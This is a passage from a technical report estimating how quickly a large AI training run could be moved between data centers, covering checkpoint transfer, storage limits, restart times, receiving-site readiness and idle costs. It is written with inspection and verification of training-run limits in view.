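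Poor preparation slows a transfer much more. When Takahashi and colleagues let the operating system hold the incoming data in memory before writing it out, the Atlanta–Tokyo rate for a single file fell to 12 Gbps. At that rate, K3's checkpoint would take more than seven hours on a link that could carry it in one. A second setting, which bypassed that memory but handled only one storage request at a time, gave 36 Gbps. Both settings were faster with several files moving at once. The second reached 81 Gbps with four files, and the first leveled off at about 47 Gbps with six. Large checkpoints usually consist of many files, so bad settings would slow them less than the single-file test suggests. An operator that already copies checkpoints between sites would also have found such faults long before it needed to move a run.

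### When storage is the limit

At 57.6 Tbps, the 140 TB checkpoint would cross in 19 seconds, but the storage at each end would have to read or write 7.2 TB per second. The flash storage unit that Takahashi and colleagues used in Tokyo has 20 drives and is rated at 35 GB per second, about one two-hundredth of that rate.

Several units working together are faster. Suppose the storage at both sites can sustain 150 GB per second, a little more than four such units would provide. At that rate, 140 TB takes about 15 minutes and 39.2 TB takes a little over 4 minutes. Since 150 GB per second equals 1.2 Tbps, any link capacity beyond that goes unused.

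A site that can hold the data should also be able to reach this speed. Each of the Tokyo units stores about 30 TB, so the 140 TB checkpoint would need five of them, and five have a combined speed of 175 GB per second. Operators could shorten the 15 minutes by adding storage or, in principle, by sending the training state directly from one cluster's memory to the other's, as training across several sites already does with corrections. To estimate relocation time, it helps to know whether the sites have a few gigabits per second of spare bandwidth, in which case the transfer takes many hours, or several hundred, in which case it takes an hour or less.

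### A published model of when moving is feasible

Tomei, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Green Distributed AI Training*, developed a formal model of such moves for a different purpose. They imagine small data centers beside wind and solar plants, with training jobs moving to wherever there is surplus power. A move is worthwhile in their model if

transfer time + loading time + downtime < 10% of the period of surplus power.

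Transfer time is checkpoint size divided by bandwidth. Loading the checkpoint adds about 10 seconds, and downtime adds 0.4 seconds. Time is the main constraint because the move uses little energy. Moving a 40 GB checkpoint at 10 Gbps takes 0.016 kilowatt-hours, which is offset by running the job on surplus power for just over a minute.

Tomei and colleagues conclude that checkpoints above 100 GB are generally impractical to move over links of 1 to 10 Gbps. That limit is stricter than their own formula requires. Their simulation assumes surplus periods of 2.5 hours, which allows 15 minutes for a move, and a 10 Gbps link can carry about 1.1 TB in that time. They also rule out transfers of five minutes or more, but the same link can carry 375 GB in five minutes. One checkpoint they list as infeasible is 280 GB, which would take less than four minutes at 10 Gbps. The relationship between size,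 bandwidth and time is sound, but the published size limits are a poor guide to which checkpoints can be moved.

Tomei and colleagues model only jobs that fit on a single GPU with 24 to 40 GB of memory. They leave out larger runs because the state of such a run is spread over many chips and cannot move as one unit. This is less of a problem for moving a checkpoint than for moving a job directly from chip to chip, since large training systems already save the pieces to storage and reload them after a failure. The transfer calculation therefore still applies to large runs, but the ten-second loading time does not, because it describes far smaller jobs.

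The same formula gives the bandwidth needed to meet any other deadline, with that deadline in place of the surplus period. Sending K3's 39.2 TB within an hour takes 87 Gbps, and sending 140 TB takes 311 Gbps. Over twelve hours, the same transfers take 7 and 26 Gbps.

### Copying while the run continues

An operator can begin copying data before deciding to move a training run. The methods Tomei and colleagues list for making larger moves feasible include placing data at the destination in advance and using incremental checkpoints, which contain only what has changed since the last checkpoint. After the first full copy, the operator only has to send recent changes.

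How much this saves depends on how the data changes. Files in sandboxes mostly stay the same from one minute to the next. In the 50 TB example, copying the 20 TB of sandbox changes as they accumulate would leave about 30 TB for the end and cut the final transfer at 100 Gbps from 67 minutes to 40. For the weights and running averages, the saving depends on how well the differences compress. If they could be compressed to a quarter of the full size (an illustrative figure), K3's final transfer would fall from 52 minutes to 13.

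The simpler method is to send every new checkpoint in full. For K3, sending a copy every hour would use 87 Gbps continuously, and sending one every day would use less than 4 Gbps. The operator could then resume from the latest copy without sending anything more, but would not reach new training steps any sooner, because the receiving site must first repeat the work done since that checkpoint was saved. Over a 100 Gbps link, a checkpoint is 52 minutes old when it finishes arriving. If both sites compute at the same speed, repeating the work therefore takes at least 52 minutes, as long as a fresh transfer. With hourly copies, it takes 82 minutes on average.

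The operator no longer depends on the link, so the source site can stop at once, and the run can resume even if the link fails or a rule blocks outgoing data.

Keeping the second site exactly up to date would require sending the corrections from every step. At 2 bytes per parameter, K3's corrections would total 5.6 TB per step. If a step took 30 seconds, the link would have to carry 1.5 Tbps for the whole run, and machines at the receiving site would have to apply each step's corrections as they arrived.

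### Carrying drives

Where the network is slow, people can carry the data on drives. The drives in the Tokyo unit hold 1.92 TB each, so K3's checkpoint would fill 21 of them and the 140 TB checkpoint would fill 73. If the servers can write to all the drives at once, the number of drives has little effect on the time. At the unit's average of 1.75 GB per second for each drive, filling them takes about 18 minutes, and reading them at the other end takes about the same time.

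Driving 300 km at 75 km per hour takes four hours, which brings the total to about 4.6 hours with either checkpoint. That is faster than a 10 Gbps link, which would need 8.7 hours for K3 and 31 hours for the larger model's 140 TB checkpoint, but slower than a 100 Gbps link in both cases. To match the drive, a link would need to run at about 19 Gbps for K3 and 68 Gbps for the larger model. Air travel extends the range but adds handling at both ends. If a 1,000 km flight took six hours from door to door, the link speeds needed to match it would fall to about 13 and 47 Gbps.

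Carrying drives compares best with a network transfer for very large collections, because the trip takes the same time however much data the drives hold. The 1,500 TB of images and video in the earlier example would occupy a 100 Gbps link for 33 hours, but the operator can send that data weeks before the move. For the checkpoint itself, drives mainly limit the delay if the connection is slow. A lost or damaged drive could require a second trip, so a careful operator would carry duplicates.

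## How long does it take to stop and restart a run?

After a checkpoint reaches the receiving site, thousands of accelerators have to load it and start working together. Large runs fail several times a day, so operators have a lot of practice restarting them, and some have published how long each step takes. These measurements come from restarts within a single cluster, so they apply to a move only to the extent that the receiving site resembles the source site.

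### Why large runs restart so often

The accelerators in a large run exchange results at every step, so when one fails, the others have to wait. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* converts this into one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a single GPU would run for almost six years between failures, but a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every half hour.

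Reliability has improved since. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day, and roughly 40% fewer per GPU than in the Llama 3 run.

The paper also puts the time between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, whereas scaling up from the smaller job would give 50 minutes. It calls the 18 minutes an estimate in one passage and production data in another, so that figure is weaker evidence than the count from the smaller job. At either rate, the operator has to recover from failures dozens of times a day. If failures came every 18 minutes and each one stopped the whole run for ten minutes, only 44% of the time would go to training. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason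 to make restarts quick, whether or not they want to move a run.

### From shutdown to the first step

For *TrainMover* (2024), Lao, Gao and colleagues obtained a breakdown from one of the largest cloud providers for jobs on 8,192 GPUs with automated recovery. The shares in the table come from UCCL's summary of their work, *When Your AI Training Cluster Crashes at 3 AM* (2026).

| Step | What happens | Minutes | Share |
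|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The system stops the training program, disconnects storage, closes the logs and clears temporary files | 0.52 | 8.0% |
| Rescheduling | It picks machines, checks their health, configures the network and launches containers (running copies of the software image) | 1.50 | 23.2% |
| Checkpoint loading | Each accelerator receives its part of the weights and optimizer state | 1.56 | 24.1% |
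| Communication setup | The accelerators find each other and open connections | 1.09 | 16.8% |
| Warm-up | The software compiles programs for the chips, allocates memory and starts reading data | 1.80 | 27.8% |
| **Total** | | **6.47** | |

The table doesn't include time for a final save, because a run that has just failed can only go back to its last checkpoint. It also assumes that the operator finds the fault instantly. A planned move requires time for a final save but none for finding a fault.

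To save a run, the accelerators first copy their state into the ordinary memory of their servers, which pauses training. The servers then write it to storage while training continues. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes ByteDance's system for this. For a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs, the pause lasted 0.59 seconds and the whole save took 51 seconds. A run that is being moved has to stop anyway, so the relevant figure is 51 seconds. Less efficient software takes longer. ByteDance's earlier jobs needed 200 seconds on average to save a 175-billion-parameter model, and in one of Lao and colleagues' small tests, saving and restarting a 39-billion-parameter model with standard software took about 400 seconds.

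Communication setup is the step whose duration grows most clearly with cluster size. Every accelerator has to join a network, detect how the hardware around it is connected, and open links to the accelerators it will work with. Lao and colleagues timed this at 50 seconds on just 64 GPUs, with three quarters of that spent opening connections. At Meta, it took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, according to Salpekar and colleagues. Meta got those times with its own version of Nvidia's communication library. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version starts training up to 11 times faster at 96,000 GPUs, so a site with only the standard library might wait much longer.

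Warm-up is slow because much of the software's setup, such as translating parts of the model into programs for the chip, happens only when real data arrives in the first step. Large models also often run as a pipeline, in which each group of accelerators holds a few layers and waits for output from the group before it, so the delays add up. In a test with a 10-billion-parameter model, the first step took about 44 seconds, six times as long as a normal step. In Meta's largest runs, it can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for later steps.

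Salpekar and colleagues found that a restart takes up to ten minutes in total at about 100,000 GPUs. That is only about one and a half times the cloud provider's figure, for a cluster twelve times as large. The comparison is rough, because the two companies use different systems and Meta did not have the resources to repeat its largest experiments to average out the noise. But it suggests that even the biggest runs can restart in minutes if everything works.

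### Replacing machines while the run continues

Most of those minutes are spent on preparation that a machine could do beforehand. Lao and colleagues built TrainMover to take advantage of this when a single machine fails or needs maintenance. The replacement machine loads an older checkpoint and runs a practice training step by itself. That step would normally need messages from the rest of the cluster, so TrainMover replays messages it recorded at the start of the run. Compilation, memory allocation and most of the network setup happen during the practice step, while the run continues.

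When the new machine is ready, the run pauses at the end of a step. The outgoing machine copies its current state directly to the new one, and the system changes only the connections to the new machine. At 1,024 GPUs, the pause lasted about 17 seconds for a planned replacement and 21 seconds after an unexpected failure. An ordinary restart took nearly 300 seconds in the same tests, even without shutdown and rescheduling. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar swaps in under 40 seconds on up to 512 GPUs. Its system copies each machine's optimizer state to a neighbor at every step, so a spare can take over while repeating almost no work.

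These times do not apply to a move between data centers, which replaces every GPU. Both systems work inside one cluster, where most machines stay in place and the new ones receive their state over fast local links. TrainMover's largest test of this kind replaced a third of the GPUs at once.

Preparing early could still shorten a move between sites. Machines at the receiving site could, in principle, practice on an older checkpoint while the source site continued to train. Rescheduling, communication setup and warm-up, which together take 4.4 of the 6.5 minutes in the cloud provider's breakdown, could then be done in advance, and the receiving site would not have to wait for the source site to shut down. That would leave little more than the 1.6 minutes of checkpoint loading. This is an inference from tests inside one cluster, but anyone setting a notice period should not count on the restart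 to cause much delay.

### A run that took half an hour to load

The best-documented slow restarts come from a much smaller run. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 63 servers, three of which were kept as spares. Loading took 33 minutes on average over 20 starts, about twenty times the cloud provider's figure for a cluster with one sixteenth as many GPUs.

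Much of the difference comes from what Lablup counted. It measured from the start of the session until the heavy reading from storage ended and the GPUs became busy. The 33 minutes therefore include loading datasets as well as the checkpoint, and probably some of the setup that the cloud provider listed as separate steps. The run also read its data in bulk at the start, filling about 200 GB of memory on each server, so it needed little from storage afterward.

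Reading the checkpoint can account for only a small part of the time. The checkpoint took up about 1.3 TB, or 13 bytes per parameter, and the storage system delivered an average of 151 GB per second during these starts. At that rate, reading it once takes about nine seconds. Even reading it separately for each of the cluster's six copies of the model would have taken less than a minute. The rest of the time went to datasets, repeated reads and waiting, but the measurements don't show how much went to each. Lablup found that requests queued on the way to storage and that a few slow machines delayed the end of all 20 starts. It doubts that a faster network would have helped much, since the storage system was running at only about a fifth of its maximum speed.

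Training was often down for far longer than the loading time. In the four cases where an automatic retry restarted the run, the median interruption was 1.9 hours. For the 17 manual recoveries, the median was 3.3 hours and the longest was 53 hours, because some faults occurred at night or on a weekend. A team that had planned a move would be ready to restart the run, so it should avoid most of those delays.

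An operator may need several attempts to restart a run, even on a cluster it knows well. In Lablup's record, only 13 of the 104 sessions that staff started by hand ever reached training. Of 12 series of automatic retries, eight failed completely, mostly because of software or network faults that a restart could not clear, and one series failed 30 times in a row. Another recovery took hours because GPU licenses had not carried over to replacement hardware. The cloud provider's 6.5-minute average covers only restarts that worked.

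### Work since the last checkpoint

If failures come at random moments, the work that a run has to repeat averages half the time between checkpoints:

**average repeated work = checkpoint interval ÷ 2**

Xie and colleagues apply this to Meta's largest runs. At 20 seconds per step, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps means saving one every 33 minutes. After a failure, the run must repeat 16.7 minutes of work on average and up to 33, which can take longer than the restart.

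For most of the Solar Open run, checkpoints were 2.2 hours apart, so a stop at a random time would lose 1.1 hours of training on average. Lablup measured a mean loss of 0.98 hours over 23 abnormal stops. This is slightly lower, probably because staff deliberately ended some sessions just after a checkpoint.

Operators choose the interval by weighing the cost of saving against the work they might lose. Epoch AI derives the standard formula for the best compromise:

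**best interval = √(2 × time per save × average time between failures)**

Lablup estimated that each save took roughly 18 to 32 seconds, depending on the stage of training. The estimates are rough because its monitoring recorded storage traffic only every 30 seconds. With 18 seconds per save and a failure every 56 hours, the best interval between saves is 45 minutes, about a third of the interval used for most of the run. The team shortened its interval to 82 minutes in the last stage. Larger clusters fail more often, so their operators have reason to save more often, which also limits the work lost in a sudden stop.

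A planned move can avoid nearly all of this loss, because the operator can save just before stopping. Saving takes less than a minute with good storage, and any realistic inspection notice leaves enough time for it. The 0.98 hours is therefore a poor estimate of the time lost in a relocation. Repeated work matters mainly when the run resumes from an older copy at the second site.

### Would a new site be as quick?

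The timings above are for clusters that had run the same job before. The estimates below extend them to a receiving site, assuming the checkpoint has arrived and enough accelerators are free.

| Receiving site | Restart time to assume | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Same chips and software, already used for jobs of this kind | 10 to 35 minutes | Inferred from measured restarts inside one cluster |
| The same, with a different number of accelerators | Up to about 6 minutes more with current software | Measured at ByteDance for one model |
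| Same chips, first start at full scale | Hours, possibly days | One measured start of more than 8 hours, the rest inferred |
| Newer chips from the same maker | Days or longer | Judgment based on reported faults, without a timing |
| Another maker's chips | Weeks | Judgment, without a measurement |

The top row assumes that the first attempt succeeds. An operator that had already rehearsed the move could do better than ten minutes.

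#### A different number of accelerators

A checkpoint consists of many pieces, each saved by one accelerator or a small group. If the source site used 2,400 GPUs and the receiving site has 4,800, the pieces no longer match the GPUs that have to load them. ByteDance engineers used to solve this with a separate job that downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result. Jobs for resuming a training run took 31 minutes on average.

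ByteCheckpoint rearranges the pieces as it loads them. It labels each piece with the part of the model it belongs to and its exact position within that part. At the new site, each accelerator works out which positions it needs, looks up the pieces that contain them and reads only those. Wan and colleagues tested this on a 70-billion-parameter model:

| GPUs before and after | Weights and optimizer state | Full training state |
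|---|---|---|
| 2,400, unchanged | 49 seconds | 72 seconds |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 62 seconds | 401 seconds |
| 4,800, unchanged | 64 seconds | 84 seconds |
| 4,800 to 2,400 | 54 seconds | 116 seconds |

The weights and optimizer state take about as long to load either way. The large increase, to nearly seven minutes, comes from the part of the training state that tracks the data. Machines that read text ahead of time hold some of it in a buffer, and the system has to divide or merge these buffers so that the run doesn't skip or repeat text. Only some machines store this information, so the others have to wait for them.

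Training runs routinely change the number of accelerators they use. ByteDance counted 1,870 cases in six months in which pre-training resumed with a different arrangement. Jobs on shared clusters also change machines when more urgent work needs theirs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* that such a change takes tens to hundreds of seconds when the state passes through a checkpoint. Their method sends the state directly between GPUs and is 2.3 to 6.4 times faster, but it saves time by leaving as much of the state as possible where it is, and none of it can stay in place when a run moves to another building.

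A run that loads successfully may still train more slowly than before. Developers split a model across chips in a way that suits a particular cluster, and Lao and colleagues warn that even small changes can slow the run, exhaust the chips' memory or leave some chips idle. The operator might therefore resume training within minutes but take longer to return to the original speed.

#### Faults that appear only at full scale

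The Solar Open team tested its setup on two to four servers without finding any serious problem. When it started the run on 60, loading took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes. The training software was making huge numbers of small, scattered reads, and the storage system could not look up the files fast enough. No single server's traffic looked unusual, so engineers from several companies had to compare their records to find the cause. They gave each machine its own files and adjusted the storage software, which brought start-up below eight minutes. (This figure probably covers a shorter part of the start-up than the 33-minute average does.)

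A receiving site that had never run a job of this size could have a similar fault, and small rehearsals might not reveal it. It could also have unidentified bad machines. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the cases in which servers were left out of a large job, often because staff already suspected them of slowing the others down. An operator new to a site would not know which servers to suspect. Epoch AI adds that new hardware tends to fail more often at first, because of manufacturing flaws and installation mistakes.

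Some of these faults are hard to find. Meta traced 37 interruptions from wrong calculations to seven servers, and the investigations took between several hours and several days. A run with such a fault could still restart on time, then stop again or continue for a while with corrupted numbers.

#### Different software versions

A run also depends on software outside its image, including each server's drivers and the firmware, which is the built-in software that controls the server's components. A fault in either can stop a run that worked elsewhere. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a firmware bug put some solid-state drives into read-only mode. A company that manages both sites can keep driver and firmware versions the same, but a customer renting machines at short notice would have less control over them.

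The Solar Open team met more basic problems because it was an early user of the B200. A compiler it relied on did not yet support the latest version of Nvidia's programming platform, so parts of the model would not compile. Other errors affected the component that relates words in a text to each other. Training speed also fell by 22% when the run expanded from 16 servers to 60, and the team had to divide the model differently to recover the lost speed. Lablup does not say how long each repair took. These problems arose with a new generation of Nvidia chips, even though the software already supported Nvidia's products.

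#### A different make of chip

Moving to another maker's chips would take the most work, mainly because of the programs that process the checkpoint. Any suitable chip can load the weights and averages, which are ordinary numbers, but developers tune the programs for one kind of chip, sometimes down to how much of it handles calculation and how much handles communication. The library that connects the accelerators also usually comes from the chip maker. Si and colleagues note that Nvidia supplies its own and that AMD does much the same.

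The operator would have to replace or adapt this software, make it fast enough to be worth using, and check that the model was still learning as before. A reasonable guess is that this would take weeks for a team doing it for the first time, though that is based on the size of the task, not on a timed example. A developer that already trains on both kinds of chip would have done most of this work already. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute further trained DeepSeek's V4 models on Huawei chips, which shows that a model can move to another maker's chips between stages of training. Switching during a run is harder because the optimizer state has to carry over as well.

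## What must be ready at the receiving site?

A restart takes minutes only if enough working accelerators are free to load the checkpoint. They must all be free at the same time, be of a type the training software supports, and be close enough together to work as one cluster. The receiving site also needs the software image, storage for new checkpoints and at least a day's supply of training data. Sending data and software ahead costs little, but holding accelerators ready costs much more because they sit idle until the run arrives.

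### Why free accelerators may be scarcer than bandwidth

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) puts the capital cost of that site at $14.0 billion for 446,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that measures the computing speed of any mix of chips in Nvidia H100s. At the cable prices given earlier, burying 1,000 km of new cable with 120 fiber pairs would cost about $60 million, or 0.4% of that. A company with one large site can therefore afford a fast link much more easily than a spare cluster.

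Companies also try hard to keep their accelerators busy. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022), which describes Microsoft's scheduling service, lists "no idling" as its first design principle. The service treats all of the company's accelerators as one shared pool and looks for spare capacity anywhere in the world. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that high-priority jobs in Meta's busiest region once needed 2.63 GPUs for every one available. A new global scheduler cut that ratio to 0.98 by spreading jobs over more regions, but high-priority jobs alone could still fill nearly every GPU in the busiest region.

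Rented GPUs may also be unavailable when a run needs to move. *CrossPipe* (2025) notes that cloud customers often cannot get a large block of GPUs in one region, and treats combining GPUs from several regions as the practical alternative. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) assumes in its model that a job may have to wait until both GPUs and bandwidth are available.

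Large AI data centers usually have some spare capacity. Epoch AI estimates that they typically draw 60–80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. But a large run can't use chips that are under repair or free for only ten minutes between jobs. Free GPUs may also be scattered. In *MonkeyTree*, Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi (2026) calculate from Alibaba's data that almost half of the company's jobs were fragmented across racks, which suggests that schedulers often have to place jobs on whatever GPUs are free.

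None of these figures measures how many accelerators a leading AI developer has free today. They make it likely, but don't prove, that a developer with fast links would wait longer for accelerators to become available than for its data to transfer.

### Three degrees of readiness

The table covers only the preparation term of the relocation formula.

| Receiving site | What has to happen first | Preparation time | Basis |
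|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared: data and software in place, machines free or quick to clear | Stop any jobs that can be interrupted | 0 to 1 hour | Measured moves of small jobs, extended by judgment |
| Working site of the same owner | Choose and stop other jobs, check machines, copy software and training data | 2 hours to 2 days | Calculated copying times, plus judgment about decisions and checks |
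| Unprepared or rented from another company | Find accelerators, agree terms, set up access and storage, test the cluster | 3 days to several weeks | Judgment, without a measured case |

A **prepared site** can run other jobs until it is needed. Microsoft's service offers several levels of guarantee for training jobs. Premium jobs get at least 95% of the computing time they would have had on dedicated GPUs (Shukla and colleagues call the percentages illustrative), while the cheapest jobs run only when there is room and can expect frequent interruptions. An owner could fill a site with the cheapest jobs and clear it when a more important run arrives. The service saves each job before stopping it, so the displaced jobs lose time but no finished work. Clearing 100,000 accelerators would involve many more jobs than the published tests did, so the estimate in the table is up to an hour.

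At a **working site** of the same owner, someone first has to decide whose jobs will stop. If the accelerators are serving customers, stopping that work degrades a commercial service and may need senior managers' approval. Staff also have to check that the machines can work together as one cluster. Copying the training data adds little time if the run starts with one day's supply and receives the rest later. If the operator copies everything first, the 132 TB of text in the earlier example takes about three hours at 100 Gbps, and the 1,500 TB of images and video takes 33 hours, which is most of the two days at the top of the range.

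An **unprepared site** may not have enough free accelerators. A new customer also has to negotiate a price, arrange security and find out which machines are faulty. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) reports that the large cloud companies test new clusters at high and rapidly changing temperatures until the early failures have passed. Many smaller providers skip much of this testing, so their customers run into the failures instead. A company that already rents part of a site could treat it as a working site, within the limits of its contract. Anthropic may be in this position at Colossus 1, which Epoch AI lists as owned by SpaceXAI and used by Anthropic.

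For inspection rules, these differences matter more than the exact hours. A developer can turn a working site into a prepared one at any time before a demand arrives. Much of that work, such as copying datasets and rehearsing restarts, also protects against ordinary failures.

### What idle capacity costs

A developer that wants certainty could keep accelerators free for the whole length of a run. Most of the cost is the loss in value of equipment that does no work:

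**idle cost per day = capital cost of the site × share held idle ÷ service life in days**

Suppose the developer reserves 100,000 H100-equivalents at a site with the costs of Fairwater Wisconsin, and the equipment lasts five years. The reserved share cost $3.1 billion to build, so it loses about $1.7 million of value a day, or $155 million over 90 days. Electricity adds little. The reserved share would draw 83 megawatts at full load, which costs about $140,000 a day at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour, and idle chips use less.

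The lost income could be larger. If customers would pay $2 per hour for each H100-equivalent (again an assumption), the developer loses $4.8 million a day, or $432 million over 90 days. These sums are large for a company but may not stop a determined state.

Clearing a site at short notice is much cheaper than keeping it empty. If the same accelerators work on interruptible jobs until the run arrives and then stand idle for one hour during the changeover, they lose about $72,000 in value. The owner must also accept delays to the displaced jobs. The high cost of idle chips therefore makes empty clusters unlikely, but it doesn't rule out prepared sites.

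### How many sites could take a frontier run?

Developers rarely publish how many chips a run uses, so the size of a frontier run has to come from estimates. Epoch AI compared a hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations with Grok 4, then the largest run to date, and found it 100 times as large. That puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the chips achieve 30% of their maximum speed, as Epoch AI assumes, and the run lasts 100 days, it needs

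5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 million seconds × 0.3) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations per second at full speed,

which is about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A run ten times as large would need a million for the same 100 days.

| Accelerators needed | Run it could complete in 100 days | Sites in Epoch AI's records |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | About the size of Grok 4 | At least 10, probably dozens |
| 500,000 | Five times as large | At least 5 |
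| 1,000,000 | Ten times as large | 2 |

The two sites in the last row are SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 1,019,000. The next three are the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle (818,000), Meta's Prometheus (770,000) and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (769,000). "Probably dozens" is inferred from power capacity. The 99 sites Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, and all but the five largest by power average 120 megawatts. With chips like those in Wisconsin, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 83 megawatts.

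These counts are rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and that it can miss smaller data centers, especially those below 100 megawatts. It also notes that a whole site doesn't necessarily work on one run. A site in the table could therefore have enough chips in total but be unable to free them for the incoming run.

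The list also changes quickly. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), Anthropic's Lake Mariner site grew from 59,000 to 293,000 H100-equivalents in one entry at the end of October, and Abilene gained 255,000 the next day. Newly installed chips may be the easiest to reserve, since no job uses them yet, but they are the least tested.

#### The right chips and the right owner

The list of suitable sites is much shorter for a particular run. Of the six sites named so far with more than 400,000 H100-equivalents, only Microsoft's two belong to the same company. The other four each have a different owner or main user, and those companies compete with one another.

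The sites on the list also differ in the make of chip they use. Anthropic uses sites with at least three makes. Lake Mariner has Google's TPUs, Amazon's own sites have its Trainium chips, and SpaceXAI, which owns Colossus 1, mainly uses Nvidia GPUs. Moving a run between them would mean changing the make of chip, which could take weeks for a team that had never done it. Huawei's site in Wuhu has four types of accelerator, three from Huawei and one from Nvidia, so its total of 53,000 H100-equivalents overstates what a job that needs a single type could use.

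How much this helps a verifier depends on the size of run that an agreement forbids. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, calculated that Fairwater Atlanta alone could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs in a month. If the limit were set at that size, almost any large AI data center could receive a forbidden run using a small part of its capacity. If exceeding the limit within 100 days took at least a million H100-equivalents, a verifier might be able to watch every suitable site.

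#### Resuming with fewer accelerators

The receiving site doesn't have to match the source site in size. A run can continue on fewer accelerators if the training state still fits in their memory, but it takes longer:

**new remaining time = old remaining time × accelerators before ÷ accelerators after**

If a run that used all of Fairwater Atlanta had 30 days left, it would need about 52 days on the 446,000 H100-equivalents in Wisconsin, assuming both sites used their chips equally well. The slower training would not lengthen the move, because relocation ends at the first useful step. A run can therefore move quickly and still lose much of its speed, and counting only the sites that match the source would miss many possible destinations.

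### What orchestration software does across sites

Orchestration software assigns jobs to machines, starts and stops them, and places their data. Without it, staff would have to prepare the receiving site by hand. Microsoft, Google and Meta have each published a paper on a system that works across clusters or regions, but none of the papers reports moving a frontier run.

#### Microsoft's Singularity

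Singularity can move a job to another cluster, data center or region without changing the job's program, because it places an intermediary between the program and the GPUs. The program sends its instructions to the intermediary, which passes them to whichever GPU the job is using at the time, so the program's memory contains nothing tied to a particular chip.

To move a job, Singularity waits until no messages are passing between the job's workers (the parallel copies of the training program). It saves the contents of the GPUs and of each worker's memory, uploads them to cloud storage and downloads them to other machines. The workers then resume at the instruction where they stopped, so the job repeats no work.

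Shukla and colleagues timed moves with their system, Singularity, on models with up to 8 billion parameters and at most 32 GPUs. The largest took 141 seconds to move, including 98 seconds for the upload and download. When it had to continue on 16 GPUs instead of 32, the move took 228 seconds. Singularity runs a job on fewer GPUs by having two workers take turns on each one, so the job runs at about half speed, with less than 3% further loss for most models. This works only if several workers hold the same part of the model. If the developer has divided the state so finely that it needs every GPU's memory, the job cannot shrink. Resizing also assumes accelerators of the same type.

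Frontier runs use thousands of times as many GPUs as these tests. Patel and colleagues report that Microsoft used Singularity for a somewhat larger job, training its Phi-3 model on 1,024 H100s, but they don't say whether that run was ever moved.

#### Google's Pathways

The Pathways system gives a program "virtual" accelerators and decides which physical ones they map to. In 2022, Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues wrote in *Pathways* that this design would in future allow a running job to be moved to other chips, but they had not yet tested this.

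They did test one job on several islands, their term for groups of accelerators with very fast internal connections. A model with 136 billion parameters, trained on two islands of 1,024 TPU cores each, reached about 97% of the speed of a single island with the same total number of cores. This suggests that a large block of chips in one place is less essential than it might seem, at least when the network between the blocks is good. The islands communicated over an ordinary data center network, so the test doesn't cover distances of hundreds of kilometers.

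#### Meta's MAST

Meta's staff submit training jobs to the MAST scheduler without choosing a region. MAST searches all regions for capacity and places both the job and its data. It decides where to put data separately from starting each job, so the data can already be in the region when the job begins.

This placement of data is the feature most relevant to relocation. A company that routinely keeps training data in several regions partly prepares many of its sites to receive a run, even without inspections in mind. The improvement at Meta's busiest region also shows that a global scheduler makes spare accelerators easier to find and, for the same reason, leaves fewer of them spare.

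#### Work from 2025 and 2026

Much of the newer research is about splitting one job across regions, since companies can't get enough chips or power in one place. *CrossPipe* plans the order of computation so that accelerators have useful work while data crosses slow links. The 2026 scheduler with the queue chooses how many GPUs a job gets in each region and the order in which the regions process the model's layers, based on the GPUs in each region, the bandwidth between regions, and regional electricity prices.

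Zabreyko and colleagues move running jobs only within one cluster. Their system shifts workers between racks to reduce network congestion, and a move took 9 seconds, not counting the job's own work. They measured this on five machines with one GPU each and simulated clusters of up to 2,048 GPUs. In the simulations, 80% of the rearrangements needed at most two moves. Such software could gather scattered free accelerators into a usable block before a large run arrives, though they did not try it at the scale of a frontier run.

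Microsoft has gone furthest in building hardware for this purpose, since the dedicated network described earlier also connects its Fairwater sites to its older supercomputers. The company hasn't published how long it takes to move a large job between sites. The older supercomputers have older chips, so a job would not move equally quickly to every connected site.

### Trials that relieve power grids

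Power shortages give companies another reason to practice clearing accelerators at short notice. In a 2025 field trial in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI managed a cluster of 256 GPUs running a typical mix of AI jobs in a commercial data center. When demand on the local grid peaked, the company's software slowed or paused the jobs that could wait. This cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours, while the more urgent jobs still performed as agreed.

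This supports the idea that an owner can free part of a site quickly if it has already sorted its jobs by urgency. It is weak evidence about relocation, because the trial reduced power within one cluster and didn't test sending a large run elsewhere. In the model described earlier, jobs do move to other sites to follow surplus wind and solar power, but only in simulation.

### Runs that already use several sites

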